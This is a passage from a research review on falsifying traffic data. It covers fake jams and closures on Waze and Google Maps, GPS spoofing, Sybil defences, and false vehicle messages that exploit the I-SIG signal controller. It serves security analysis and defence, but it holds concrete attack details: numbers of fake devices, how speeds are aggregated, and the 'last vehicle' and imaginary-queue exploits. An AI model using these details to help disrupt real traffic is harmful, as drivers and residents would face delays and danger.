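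Spare capacity matters just as much. If each extra driver slowed the local road by only 0.005 minutes, as on the highway, 1,500 drivers would already be using the local road before the false closure report. If 30% of drivers then believed the report, it would have no lasting effect. If all of them believed it, trips would take 35 minutes instead of 95.

Detours can jam even when the traffic data is accurate. Cornacchia and colleagues mention Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, where apps sent so many drivers off congested highways in 2017 that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. In October 2024, drivers following Google Maps around highway queues jammed villages in an Italian mountain area.

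Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome as more drivers followed the same navigation service. When everyone followed it, traffic used 4% to 14% fewer roads than when nobody did. In heavy traffic in Rome, each service cut emissions most when 20% to 70% of drivers followed it, and at higher shares one service raised emissions by up to 9.1% above the level with nobody following it. The services' routes were based on typical traffic and didn't adapt to the simulated jams, so the results probably exaggerate the crowding. Still, the more drivers follow one service, the more drivers a false road closure on it can divert at once.

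### How accurate readings limit the damage

In the example of the false 10-minute delay, the app's accurate reading for the local road prevented a much worse jam. The app showed the road slowing, so drivers stopped switching to it. If the app had kept showing 27 minutes for the local road and 37 for the highway, all 4,000 drivers would have taken the local road, and the trip would have taken 95 minutes. Without fresh readings from the detour, a moderate false delay can do as much damage as a false closure report that everyone believes.

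Frequent updates reduce this risk. With an update every 15 minutes, 1,000 of the 4,000 drivers set out between updates. With one every two minutes, the longer of the two refresh intervals that Derrow-Pinion and colleagues tested for Google Maps, about 133 do. But even an app that updates constantly can't measure a jam before it forms, so some drivers will already be on their way to it.

Accurate readings from the attacked road also make an attack harder. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) tested this in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles over a day. Half of the vehicles used a navigation service that averaged the speeds reported on each road over the last five minutes. The attacker added fake users who reported crawling traffic. One fake user was enough to divert a chosen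 driver on roads with no honest users, but it took between 4 and 12 on roads that had them.

This protection weakens as the attack succeeds. If 100 honest drivers report 60 mph, 100 fake users who report standing still bring the average down to 30 mph. If 80 of the honest drivers then avoid the road, 20 fake users are enough to keep the average at 30 mph. Söderhäll and colleagues also note that an attacker could use fewer fake users once many honest ones have left.

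In 54 larger attacks, the fake users made up about 3% of the service's users but 76% of those on the targeted roads. For drivers who avoided those roads, the attacks increased travel time by an average of 20% over the part of the trip where their route changed. If that part normally takes 10 minutes of a 30-minute trip, the whole trip takes two minutes longer, or about 7%. Travel times showed no clear trend among drivers who still used the targeted roads, so the 20% is not an estimate of delay across the city.

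### Making a slow road look clear

*Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (2020) distinguishes fake congestion from "fake road de-congestion", in which false reports of normal speeds hide a real jam and draw more drivers into it. Fake de-congestion can be far more harmful. If the app always showed 15 minutes for the local road, the travel time when it is empty, 3,000 drivers would take it and each would need 75 minutes. Total travel time would be 240,000 vehicle-minutes, more than twice the usual figure.

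It would be hard to keep up this deception with fake phones, because every driver who joins the jam adds an accurate slow reading. An attacker who can edit the service's travel times directly doesn't have that problem.

In *Vulnerability assessment of large-scale urban road network under emerging disinformation attacks*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) modelled an attacker with that kind of control in San Francisco. They calculated the user equilibrium for about 180,000 vehicles. They then replaced the travel times on one, five or ten important segments with false ones and recalculated the equilibrium, assuming that every driver believed the false times. The table shows the change in total travel time when they falsified the times on ten segments, averaged over seven ways of choosing the segments.

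| False travel time | Change in total travel time |
|---|---|
| Time on an empty road | +3.25% |
| Halfway between the empty-road time and the true time | +0.96% |
| 10% below the true time | +0.02% |
| 10% above the true time | −0.001% |
| 50% above the true time | +0.21% |

As on the two roads, a small false delay did no harm, and making busy roads look empty did the most harm. The worst attack raised the total by 5.3%. It targeted segments that carried heavy traffic and lay on many of the shortest paths through the city. The false times stayed fixed no matter how many drivers arrived, so the model left out the correction that accurate data from phones would provide.

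Meng and colleagues estimate that the worst attack would cost $79 million a year, although it affected only 0.12% of the city's main road segments. They assume that the attack succeeds on all 250 working days, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the attacks as short-lived. By the same method, a single day would cost about $317,000.

Connected vehicles that pass data to one another could give an attacker another way to suppress accurate readings. *On data integrity attacks against route guidance* (2017) describes an attack in which a compromised vehicle can falsify both its own traffic information and the information it forwards. *Data integrity attacks against dynamic route guidance* proposes filtering out forged data as it moves through the vehicle network.

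### Would drivers follow false directions?

In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) asked people how likely they were to act on false traffic messages. Of 3,301 online participants shown a text message that reported an accident and advised using other roads, 89% rated their likelihood of following it at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. For a sign announcing that the road ahead was closed, 97% of 1,000 participants gave a rating of 6 or higher. Only 50% gave such a rating for going to a shop after a message about a one-day sale.

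These answers probably overstate how many drivers would comply. A rating of 6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of changing route, and nobody in the survey had to weigh an unfamiliar detour against a familiar road. Waniek and colleagues recognised that participants might exaggerate, so they simulated a wide range of compliance rates.

Their simulation covered a day of traffic in Chicago, with more than five million trips. The attacker needed only a map to choose the ten street directions that lay on the largest number of shortest paths across the city, and falsely warned drivers away from them. When half of the drivers complied, 9.3% of all trips became slower and 7.3% became faster. With ten randomly chosen targets, 5.5% became slower and 5.6% became faster.

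Long delays increased much faster than compliance. When 25% of drivers complied, about 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer. When 75% complied, about 29,300 did, which is 27 times as many but still only about 0.6% of trips.

Concentrating the ten targets in the business district put more traffic on the nearest streets than spreading them across the city. When 75% of drivers complied, streets within 50 metres of a target carried about 6,500 extra vehicles over the day, compared with 5,900 when the targets were spread out. The effect was also noticeable up to 2 km away.

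Waniek and colleagues also proved that finding the most damaging set of streets is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case quickly. This offers little protection, because an attacker doesn't need the best targets. The simple method in the simulation did much more harm than choosing streets at random.

The long delays are probably longer than an attack through a navigation app would cause. Simulated drivers took the shortest route by distance that avoided the targets and stayed on it even when it became congested. The warnings also lasted 24 hours. This is like the two-road example in which the app keeps showing 27 minutes for the local road while it fills up. Waniek and colleagues acknowledge that using the fastest routes would be more realistic, but recalculating them for millions of trips would have taken too much computing power.

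Other evidence suggests that a single compliance rate is too simple. *The Impact of Potentially Realistic Fabricated Road Sign Messages on Route Change* found that participants' responses varied with the message and with their attitudes and socioeconomic standing. Participants who were more likely to change route were also more likely to slow down. A false sign could therefore cause a little real congestion on its own road before anyone leaves it.

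In a summary of research at Purdue University, Ka reports that accounting for differences in drivers' compliance produced stronger disruptions than assuming that everyone complies. This may be because an attacker who knows how drivers respond can choose more effective lies.

### What happens when drivers stop trusting the app

Over several weeks, drivers can learn that an app is unreliable. Ka and Ukkusuri (2026) simulated this in *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation*, using a small benchmark network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Each day, drivers chose routes by combining their own experience with the app's guidance. If the guidance for a group of drivers was wrong by more than six minutes on average, the group's trust in it fell. Smaller errors raised trust, but a good day counted only a fifth as much as a bad one.

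For 50 days, the attacker understated the travel time of every route that used any of ten central road segments. The table compares drivers whose trust never changed with drivers who learned from their trips.

| Understatement of travel time | Increase in total travel time, constant trust | Increase in total travel time, changing trust |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
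| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

When drivers lost trust in the app, this removed about 91% of the harm from the 70% lie but almost none from the 30% lie, because the smaller errors were too small for drivers to notice. The 30% lie therefore did about twice as much damage as the 70% lie over the 50 days. Drivers also took time to lose trust, and under the 100% lie, total travel time rose to 54% above normal before they stopped believing the app.

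The choice of roads also mattered here, since falsifying ten random segments with the 30% lie caused no measurable harm. On a larger network based on Anaheim, California, the loss of trust removed about 85% of the harm from the 70% lie.

Ka and Ukkusuri also varied the share of connected automated vehicles, which relied on the guidance more than the other groups did. With constant trust, raising this share from zero to 100% increased the extra travel time under the 70% lie from 29.0% to 66.5%. With changing trust, the extra travel time rose only from 2.5% to 5.3%. The study's simplified two-road model predicts that the harm grows with the square of reliance on the guidance. Reliance rose by a factor of 1.59, so the model predicts that the harm would grow by a factor of 2.52. With constant trust, the extra travel time grew by a factor of 2.29.

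These numbers depend on assumptions about trust that the study didn't measure in real drivers. The attack was also unusually easy to notice, because drivers who followed the guidance had longer trips than the app had predicted. A fake jam is harder to notice because the predicted time can be correct. On the two roads, the app predicts a 35-minute trip for the 1,000 drivers on the local road, and their trip does take 35 minutes. Unless they hear that the highway was faster, they have no reason to distrust the app, so the 91% reduction probably doesn't apply to fake jams.

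Lost trust also causes problems after an attack. When the 100% lie ended, traffic in Sioux Falls returned to normal at once, but drivers' trust took about 77 days to recover. During that time, they would be less likely to follow warnings about a real crash.

### Few studies connect the forecaster to the road

None of these simulations of deceived drivers includes a neural forecaster. Söderhäll et al. used a five-minute average instead. Meng et al. and Ka and Ukkusuri put false travel times directly into the guidance.

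Two other simulations do the same but let the attack change from moment to moment. Eghtesad, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks*, used software that learns by trial and error which roads to falsify at each step, within a limit on the total change. Every driver follows whichever route looks fastest and checks again at each junction. The 2026 follow-up, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, makes compliance partial. A driver chooses a road with a probability proportional to

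exp(−θC)

where C is the apparent time to the destination by that road and θ sets how strongly drivers respond to differences. If θ is 0.1 per minute and there are two choices, 27% of drivers still take the one that looks 10 minutes slower. Both studies assume that the attacker knows every vehicle's position and destination, so they estimate something close to the worst case.

Studies that connect an attacked forecaster to a traffic simulator seem to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Most recent studies either examine only the forecast, as Zhang does, or start with a false travel time. Wang and colleagues came closer with a simulation that fed false queue estimates to a signal controller and measured the delay, but it covered only one junction and did not include route choice.

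The two kinds of result can't simply be combined, because drivers who change route also change the next readings. If a false jam diverts drivers from a freeway, uncompromised sensors there will soon measure faster traffic, while those on the detour measure slower traffic. Both changes could bring the forecasts closer to the truth, but recorded data contains neither. It is therefore unclear whether Zhang's false forecast of 31 mph would last for five minutes or for a whole rush hour.

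## Can a navigation app be made to show a jam or closure that does not exist?

Researchers have put false jams on Waze, and an artist put one on Google Maps. In the Waze experiments, the false jam also changed the app's recommended route. Most of the evidence on false closures comes from errors in Google Maps, which sent drivers onto minor roads in Germany, Iceland and Scotland.

### Fifteen simulated drivers on a campus

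Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues made Waze show a false jam on the campus roads of the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel (*Exploiting Social Navigation*, 2014). They ran 15 copies of the app on a computer, each simulating a driver and reporting false positions. Waze marked the road in red and gave its average speed as 8 km/h. After the attack, the app switched its recommendation from a 1.5 km route that took three minutes to a 1.6 km route that took four.

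Anyone who took the new route would have lost about a minute, but the paper doesn't report that any real driver took it. The researchers had chosen the campus because it was fairly closed off. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the simulated drivers stopped.

The attackers' first attempts failed. Waze ignored groups of stationary vehicles, probably because people often open the app before they set off. It also ignored slow driving, because traffic on the campus is always slow. The jam appeared only after the simulated drivers had made the road look faster than usual, which suggests that Waze compared current speeds with earlier ones. The attackers could therefore falsify the baseline as well as the current speed. A single session would hardly change a 17-week average like the one in Google's arrival-time model.

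The researchers had also programmed the simulated drivers to behave irregularly, as people do. When they removed this feature, the jam still appeared.

False reports of obstacles had less effect than false positions. The reports appeared on other users' maps for about 20 minutes but didn't change the recommended route. Even a report labelled as a traffic jam produced only a notice, though a driver might still avoid a road with several warnings on it. Ben Sinai and colleagues didn't try to report a false closure because they thought the risk to real users was too great.

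### A thousand "ghost riders"

In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) increased the number of simulated vehicles, which they called ghost riders, to 1,000, all running on one server. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied data poisoning.) For an hour in the middle of the night, the ghost riders reported driving slowly along an empty highway in rural Texas. A jam appeared on Waze after five minutes and stayed there for the rest of the test.

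An attacker wouldn't need that many on an empty road. A single slow vehicle was enough to create a jam on every such road the researchers tried, including 18 in five US states and British Columbia. The harder task is to outvote real drivers. To find out how Waze combined conflicting speeds, the researchers sent slow and fast simulated vehicles along the same road and fitted a formula to the speeds that the app displayed:

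displayed speed = (n₁ × v₁ + n₂ × v̄) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of vehicles in the larger and smaller groups, v₁ is the larger group's speed, and v̄ is the average speed of all the vehicles. The formula uses v̄ in place of the smaller group's speed, which pulls the result towards v₁.

Suppose 20 honest drivers report 60 mph and the fake ones report 10 mph.

| Fake vehicles | Plain average (mph) | Speed under the fitted formula (mph) |
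|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 43.3 | 54.4 |
| 40 | 26.7 | 15.6 |

Ten fake vehicles lower the displayed speed by only a third as much as they would lower a plain average. But once fake vehicles are in the majority, the honest readings lose influence instead. The simulation by Söderhäll and colleagues used a plain average, so for a service with a rule like this one, it probably overstates the effect of a few fake users and understates the effect of many.

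Honest drivers can also clear a false jam quickly. The jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes when nobody else drove past, but disappeared within two to five minutes once the combined speed returned to normal. The attacker has to keep sending slow readings to keep it on the map. In a 50-minute test, three slow simulated vehicles outweighed two fast ones when both groups returned every ten minutes.

Waze also rerouted one of the researchers' own users mid-trip when the false jam made a detour look faster. The researchers worked mainly between two and five in the morning, watched for real Waze users within miles of each test, and stopped two tests when some came near. They believe no real driver was affected.

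The false jams stayed on Waze and didn't appear on Google Maps. False reports of accidents, roadworks and objects on the road did appear there, about two minutes after the researchers filed them on Waze, and also lasted about half an hour. An attacker could therefore use Waze to reach users of Google Maps, the larger app, but only with false reports.

The researchers told Google about their findings. An April 2016 update greatly reduced the location data that Waze collected, making individual users harder to track, but Wang and colleagues warned that simulated devices remained a problem.

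### Ninety-nine real phones

In 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 second-hand phones through the streets. Malwarebytes' *Google Maps* (2020) calls this a performance piece. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* reports that Google Maps changed the street from green to red even though there were no cars around. Neither source mentions any driver being diverted.

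Weckert's phones were real and reported their true positions. The only false part was the implication that each phone was in a separate car. Checking each phone individually would therefore reveal nothing wrong, but a service could compare phones and look for signs such as 99 of them always staying within a metre or two of one another.

Researchers have also studied Sybil attacks on Google Maps. Eryonucu's poster *ARGUS*, on keeping fake users out of such services, cites a 2022 paper by Eryonucu and Papadimitratos on attacks against Google Maps that "forge the image of city life". Papadimitratos also worked on the Ingolstadt simulation.

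| Demonstration | False data | What the app showed | Real drivers diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Sinai and colleagues, on Waze | 15 simulated drivers | A jam and a new route | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues, on Waze | 1 to 1,000 simulated vehicles | A jam and a new route | None, as far as the researchers know |
| Weckert, on Google Maps | 99 real phones in a handcart | A red street | None reported |

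All three changed the app's estimate of current traffic. None tested a learned forecaster, so they can't show whether a model like Google's would have predicted the jam to last, spread or clear. The Waze experiments are also more than ten years old.

Weckert's result is weaker than the other two in one respect, because a red line doesn't prove that the app would have routed anyone around the street. A fault in July 2026 showed that the display can change without affecting routing. *It's not just you* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the coloured traffic lines had vanished from Google Maps for many users, while route calculations and closures still worked. In the Waze experiments, the researchers checked the route as well as the colour.

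### Closures that appeared by mistake

On 29 May 2025, Google Maps showed large parts of the German motorway network as closed. It was Ascension Day, the start of a four-day weekend, and traffic was already heavy. The false closures appeared around Hamburg, Berlin, Frankfurt and other cities, and in Belgium and the Netherlands. Police in several places couldn't confirm any of them, according to CarSifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed* (2025).

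For about two hours, Google Maps wrongly showed German motorways as closed. Thubron (2025), in *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*, reports that drivers trying to avoid the false closures caused huge jams on smaller roads, while the motorways were probably quieter than usual. Apple Maps and Waze showed traffic moving freely.

Google attributed the closures to "a technical issue" and removed them, but didn't say what had gone wrong. It said its map data came from a mix of users, public sources and other companies. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025) left open whether the cause was a malfunction or something "more nefarious". These reports contain no evidence of an attack, and Google's statement points to an accident. Waze, which Google also owns, showed the roads as open, which suggests that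 the error was in something the two apps don't share.

In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 in Scotland as closed and sent drivers onto a single-track road near the Perthshire villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig. Two-way traffic soon overwhelmed the road. Some drivers had to reverse to get out, according to *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026), which draws on a BBC report. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the three villages were paralysed for a whole weekend and some residents couldn't leave home. Google said it had fixed the error, but people still reported traffic problems days later.

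Neither article gives the number of diverted vehicles or the length of the delays, so the case can't be compared directly with the simulations. It does show that a false closure can block a real road. A single-track road has almost no spare capacity, and vehicles that meet must find a place to pass. Delays on such a road would rise far more steeply with traffic than on the local road in the two-road example, so even a small share of the A9's traffic could jam it.

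Google Maps has made similar errors elsewhere:

- In September 2025, it showed Reykjanesbraut, the road between Reykjavík and Iceland's main airport, as closed for 24 hours. Iceland Monitor's *Google Maps error says Reykjanesbraut is closed* (2025) reported that many travellers were sent through Krýsuvík instead.
- During earlier roadworks on the A9 near Perth, it diverted traffic through Almondbank and other villages although the road was open, according to The Courier's *Frustration as Google Maps diverts A9 traffic through Perthshire villages*.
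- In northern Italy, it told drivers to leave the Brenner motorway between Bolzano and Trento. 9colonne's *Phantom closure on the Brenner highway* notes that the motorway was fully passable and that a similar error had occurred the previous spring.
- In British Columbia, it listed Highway 5 as closed for weeks, as CTV News' *Google Maps incorrectly suggests weeks-long closure on major B.C. highway* reported.

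Roadworks were under way in the first three of these cases, but the roads stayed open. One likely explanation is that a partial restriction was recorded as a full closure somewhere between the road authority and the map. In Iceland, unclear signs may have contributed, although the road authority blamed Google. An attacker could exploit the same weakness, because a false closure is more believable on a road where people expect roadworks.

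### Why a false closure can do more harm than a false jam

In the two-road example, a false jam diverted drivers only until the detour looked equally slow. Drivers who stay on the road or return to it also send true readings that help to clear the false jam from the app.

A false closure has no such limit, because the app stops considering the road. It will recommend a detour even if the detour takes an hour longer than the open road. Drivers who trust the closure avoid the road, so their phones no longer send the readings from it that could show it is open.

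Suppose 200 app users an hour normally drive along a road, or about 17 every five minutes. If a false jam diverts half of them, about eight phones still report normal speeds in each five-minute period. If a false closure diverts 90%, fewer than two do. A road that is really closed could produce the same number, since residents and construction vehicles may still use part of it. A false closure therefore becomes harder to distinguish from a real one as more drivers avoid the road.

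This is a particular problem for Waze's automatic check, which relies on probe data to catch false closures. The check works best on busy roads where many people ignore the app or use it without asking for directions, and worst on quiet roads or where nearly everyone follows the same service.

The missing readings can't fully explain the cases above, though. Reykjanesbraut and the A9 are major roads, and many of the drivers still using them presumably carried phones that reported their positions. The closures remained on Google Maps anyway. Either the software didn't compare the closures with the traffic data, or it gave the closures more weight.

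Giving closures more weight is reasonable up to a point, because wrongly reopening a road can be worse than wrongly closing it. Thubron mentions a lawsuit by the family of a North Carolina man who drove off a collapsed bridge while following directions from Google Maps. A rule that reopened roads after a few vehicles had passed would clear false closures sooner, but it might send drivers towards a flood or a missing bridge. When the data conflict, it is probably better to ask the road authority quickly.

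Getting Google to remove a false closure can be difficult. An official at the Icelandic road authority said reaching the company "isn't always easy", according to Iceland Monitor's *Google fixes the error that showed Reykjanesbraut as closed* (2025). British Columbia's transport ministry had told Google about errors on Highway 5 "to no avail". But in Thuringia, in eastern Germany, a police complaint led Google to correct false tunnel closures in early May 2025. If a road authority can't get a closure shown by mistake removed for a day, one faked deliberately could last just as long.

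### False positions from honest phones

Phones work out their position from satellite signals, which are weak by the time they reach the ground. An attacker with a radio transmitter can jam these signals, leaving the phone without a satellite position, or spoof them, giving it a false one. Spoofing can make honest users' phones send false probe data without their knowledge.

*Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* describes how an attacker might spoof the locations of phones in a crowd at a concert or sports event, so that people in Rome, for example, would appear to be on a street in Manhattan. The attacker wouldn't need any accounts, and the phones could have years of genuine history. The same technique could hide a real jam by making the phones in it appear to be elsewhere. The paper doesn't test these attacks on a live map.

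The Manhattan example would be fairly easy to detect, because thousands of phones would appear to cross the Atlantic in an instant. The paper suggests that services look for such mass movements. A shift of a few hundred metres onto a parallel road would be harder to notice, but the attacker would have to make the phones appear to move along it at a believable speed. Interference that placed every phone at one fixed point might not create a false jam. Waze ignored the stationary vehicles in the Technion experiment, although another service might respond differently.

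Interference with satellite positioning over a wide area could do harm even if nobody intended to affect traffic data. Where phones lose their positions, a navigation service has fewer live readings and must rely more on historical speeds. It would then be slower to notice a real jam and have less data to disprove a false closure.

A phone can detect some spoofing by comparing its satellite position with a rough estimate from nearby mobile masts. The estimate is too imprecise for navigation but good enough to show that a phone in Rome isn't in New York. However, an attacker who controls the phone can switch the check off.

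### Can a service tell real contributors from fake ones?

An attacker can simulate many vehicles without buying a phone for each one. Wang and colleagues found that one program could register 1,000 Waze accounts in a day, and that one ordinary server could probably run tens of thousands of simulated devices. Most proposed defences therefore try to make each false contributor cost as much as a real phone.

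Device attestation, the most direct of these, uses the phone's hardware to prove cryptographically that a genuine copy of the app is running on a real, unmodified device. The service can then ignore data from programs that only imitate the app. Encrypting the connection isn't enough, because the attacker owns the phone at one end and can study what the app sends. But attestation wouldn't have stopped Weckert, whose phones were genuine, and it doesn't detect a false satellite signal.

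Navigation apps could also check reports against mobile network data. Ben Sinai and colleagues proposed requiring a valid phone number and comparing each reported position with the location of the mast that carries the phone's data. An attacker would then have to buy many SIM cards and place the equipment near the target road. The researchers considered this the most secure option, but it requires help from network operators, who may charge for it. Requiring a phone number alone is weak protection, since Wang and colleagues found ways around Waze's text-message verification.

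Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, in *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification*, also look for fake contributors by checking whether they are physically present. *ARGUS* is designed to stop them when they register.

#### Linking phones that have met

Wang and colleagues designed a defence that uses Wi-Fi to verify that phones are near each other. When two Waze users are close together, the server has one phone broadcast a random code and the other send back the code it receives. In road tests at about 65 mph, phones less than 80 metres apart received the code 98% of the time.

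Over weeks, these meetings form a network. Real phones meet many other real phones, but a simulated phone can't receive a Wi-Fi signal on the road, so it can only report meetings with other simulated phones or with real phones the attacker owns. The simulated phones therefore connect to the rest of the network only through those few real phones.

The service then measures how easily a short random walk can reach each phone. The walk starts from a trusted point, such as a café's Wi-Fi network, and repeatedly follows a link to another device. Suppose one in every 100 links from the honest part of the network leads to the attacker. The chance that a four-step walk enters the fake part is

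1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If 1,000 of the 11,000 phones in the network are fake, they make up 9% of the phones but receive less than half that share of the visits. The service ranks phones by visits relative to their number of links and treats those near the bottom as suspicious.

The researchers tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. They measured how often a random fake user ranked below a random real one, so 100% would be perfect and 50% no better than guessing. When the attacker used one real phone, the figure stayed above 98%, even after that phone had recorded 50,000 meetings. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to reduce it to 50%. Smaller groups of fake users were somewhat harder to detect, and the figure was 90% for a group of 20.

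The defence would make large attacks much harder, but it would probably protect quiet roads less well. New users and people in remote areas meet few other drivers, so they could receive low scores despite doing nothing wrong. If the service ignored them, it would lose honest readings on the same roads where one fake vehicle can create a false jam. The simulation used an invented pattern of meetings between drivers rather than real Waze data.

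Wang and colleagues say that even 100 real phones would be costly for an attacker. But Weckert collected 99 for an art project, so the cost may not deter someone with a strong financial or political motive.

#### Account history and confirmation

A service can also give more weight to accounts with a long record of accurate data. Waze already told users in 2014 that their reports would gain influence as they reached higher levels. But Ben Sinai and colleagues raised the ratings of their simulated drivers by driving them around the campus for a few hours and reporting obstacles. A longer qualifying period would slow attackers, but a patient attacker could prepare the accounts in advance. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* adds that fake accounts can improve one another's scores.

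The next table compares how well these checks would probably work against three sources of misleading probe data. In the handcart case, the positions are true and only the implied number of cars is false.

| Check | Simulated phones | Real phones in a handcart | Honest phones with spoofed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | Blocks most | No effect | No effect |
| Comparison with mobile masts | Blocks those far from the road | No effect | Detects large shifts |
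| Links between phones that have met | Makes large groups expensive | Limited effect | No effect |
| Account history | Delays the attack | Delays the attack | No effect |

Attestation and account history establish whether a contributor is genuine, but they do not detect when a genuine phone has the wrong position. A service would also need to check the data itself, for example by comparing phone speeds with those from roadside sensors.

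Navigation apps usually check user reports by asking other drivers. As of 2015, Waze deleted a report after two users in a row marked it "not there". This works well on a busy road with honest drivers, but an attacker with several accounts can confirm a false report to keep it on the map, or mark genuine reports as wrong until they disappear. Drivers who take the detour can't confirm or reject the report because they never reach the place.

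Google Maps normally removes reports that other users don't confirm, which limits the damage a false one can do. In October 2026, however, a fault left many unconfirmed reports in place. McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, found old reports of crashes and other hazards around Chicago, Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Iowa City, and users said that some had stayed for hours or days. There is no sign that anyone caused the fault deliberately, but while it lasted, a false report could have misled drivers for days without the attacker having to confirm it.

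## What can false vehicle messages and sensor readings do to signals and freeway control?

A signal controller predicts which vehicles will reach a junction in the next few seconds or minutes and sets the lights to suit them. False data can therefore delay traffic as soon as the next change of lights. This can happen without deceiving any driver, because drivers can ignore a false detour but have to obey a red light.

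### How I-SIG plans a green light

Much of the research concerns I-SIG, the Intelligent Traffic Signal System, which the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) sponsored. Equipped vehicles broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second. A roadside unit, a radio combined with a small computer, receives these messages and estimates each vehicle's arrival time by dividing its distance from the stop line by its speed. A car 150 metres away travelling at 15 metres per second should arrive in ten seconds.

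The software counts the vehicles expected to arrive each second, up to 130 seconds ahead, for each of eight movements, such as a left turn from one approach. It then searches for the order and length of greens that give the least total delay, estimating each vehicle's delay as the time between its arrival and its release from the queue. Each stage of the plan covers all the movements on one of the two streets, and the software plans again with new messages before each stage.

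### One car that never arrives

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a single vehicle could disrupt I-SIG by reporting a false position and speed. The attacker's car used its true identity and could be parked nearby, for example at a petrol station. The researchers simulated medium traffic at a typical American junction and took 873 snapshots, each when I-SIG had to make a plan. For each snapshot, they added one false vehicle, tried all 1,048 combinations of its arrival time and movement, and kept the most damaging one.

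When every vehicle had a radio, the false vehicle increased total delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average. That is about 1,080 seconds per plan, or roughly 11 seconds for each of the 100 or so vehicles at the junction. Field tests had found that I-SIG reduced delay by 26.6%, so Chen and colleagues calculated that an attack would leave traffic 23.4% worse off than without the system:

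(1 − 0.266) × 1.681 = 1.234

This figure is approximate, because it multiplies a reduction measured on real roads by an increase calculated from snapshots of simulated traffic.

One vehicle in a hundred could have this much effect because I-SIG planned only two stages ahead, which gave each movement only one green. The software also put minimising the number of unserved vehicles ahead of minimising total delay, so it had to hold the green for a vehicle due very late.

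Suppose the last real car on the main street will arrive in 15 seconds, and 20 cars are waiting on the cross street. If a false vehicle reports that it will arrive in 35 seconds, the main street stays green 20 seconds longer, and the waiting cars are delayed by a combined 400 seconds. Making the late vehicle wait for the next green might delay it by 40 seconds, but a two-stage plan doesn't include a next green. Chen and colleagues call this weakness the "last vehicle advantage".

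I-SIG's developers limited planning to two stages because a plan has to be ready within the shortest permitted green, usually five to seven seconds. Two-stage planning took up to about 1.2 seconds on their roadside units, but three-stage planning took more than three, which they considered too risky. Without an attack, two-stage plans caused only 6.5% more delay than five-stage plans. But the most damaging false vehicle increased delay by 68.1% with two stages, compared with 11.5% with five.

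### Imaginary queues

When fewer than 95% of vehicles have radios, I-SIG estimates where the others are. It assumes that the queue ends at the stopped, radio-equipped vehicle farthest from the stop line, and that there is one vehicle every 6.56 metres ahead of it. A false report of a car stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane would therefore add about 30 imaginary vehicles to the estimate.

To test a sustained attack, Chen and colleagues filmed an hour of afternoon traffic at a real junction, counted the vehicles and recreated the junction in a simulator. They then attacked every plan for an hour, limiting their computation to what a laptop could do in the few seconds available. The table shows the increase in total delay. The attacker used a late vehicle in every case except five-stage planning with partly equipped traffic, where imaginary queues worked better.

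| Vehicles with radios | Two-stage planning | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead almost eliminated the harm when every vehicle had a radio, but roughly tripled it when smaller shares of vehicles had one. A five-stage plan can make some real vehicles wait for a later green, and a continuing attack can cause them to be postponed again. In the snapshots, a single fake queue increased delay by only about a third, so most of the increase came from repetition.

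The delays grew especially long once cars waiting to turn left overflowed their short lane and blocked traffic going straight. In one run, this began after about 19 minutes. Nearly 600 vehicles arrived during the rest of the hour, and 22% of them needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took 28 seconds.

Faster roadside computers would therefore fix only one of the two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues recommend them but consider a better algorithm for traffic where only some vehicles have radios more urgent. They cite a USDOT estimate that 95% of vehicles would have radios 25 to 30 years after the government required them in new cars.

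The percentages describe increases in delay, not total travel time. If 20 minutes of a one-hour trip are delay, a 46.2% increase makes the trip about 69 minutes long. Chen and colleagues say it would take nearly an hour and a half, but that would be true only if the whole hour were delay. The attacker also needs a vehicle at every junction they want to disrupt.

### Attacking a controller without knowing its program

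I-SIG's software is public, so the attacker could run a copy to find the most damaging message. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, instead assumed that the program was secret. Their attacker listened to the vehicles' messages and to the signal timings that the roadside unit broadcasts, then trained a surrogate model to predict the timings from the messages. After 30 simulated hours, the surrogate could run the junction with only 1.5% more delay than I-SIG.

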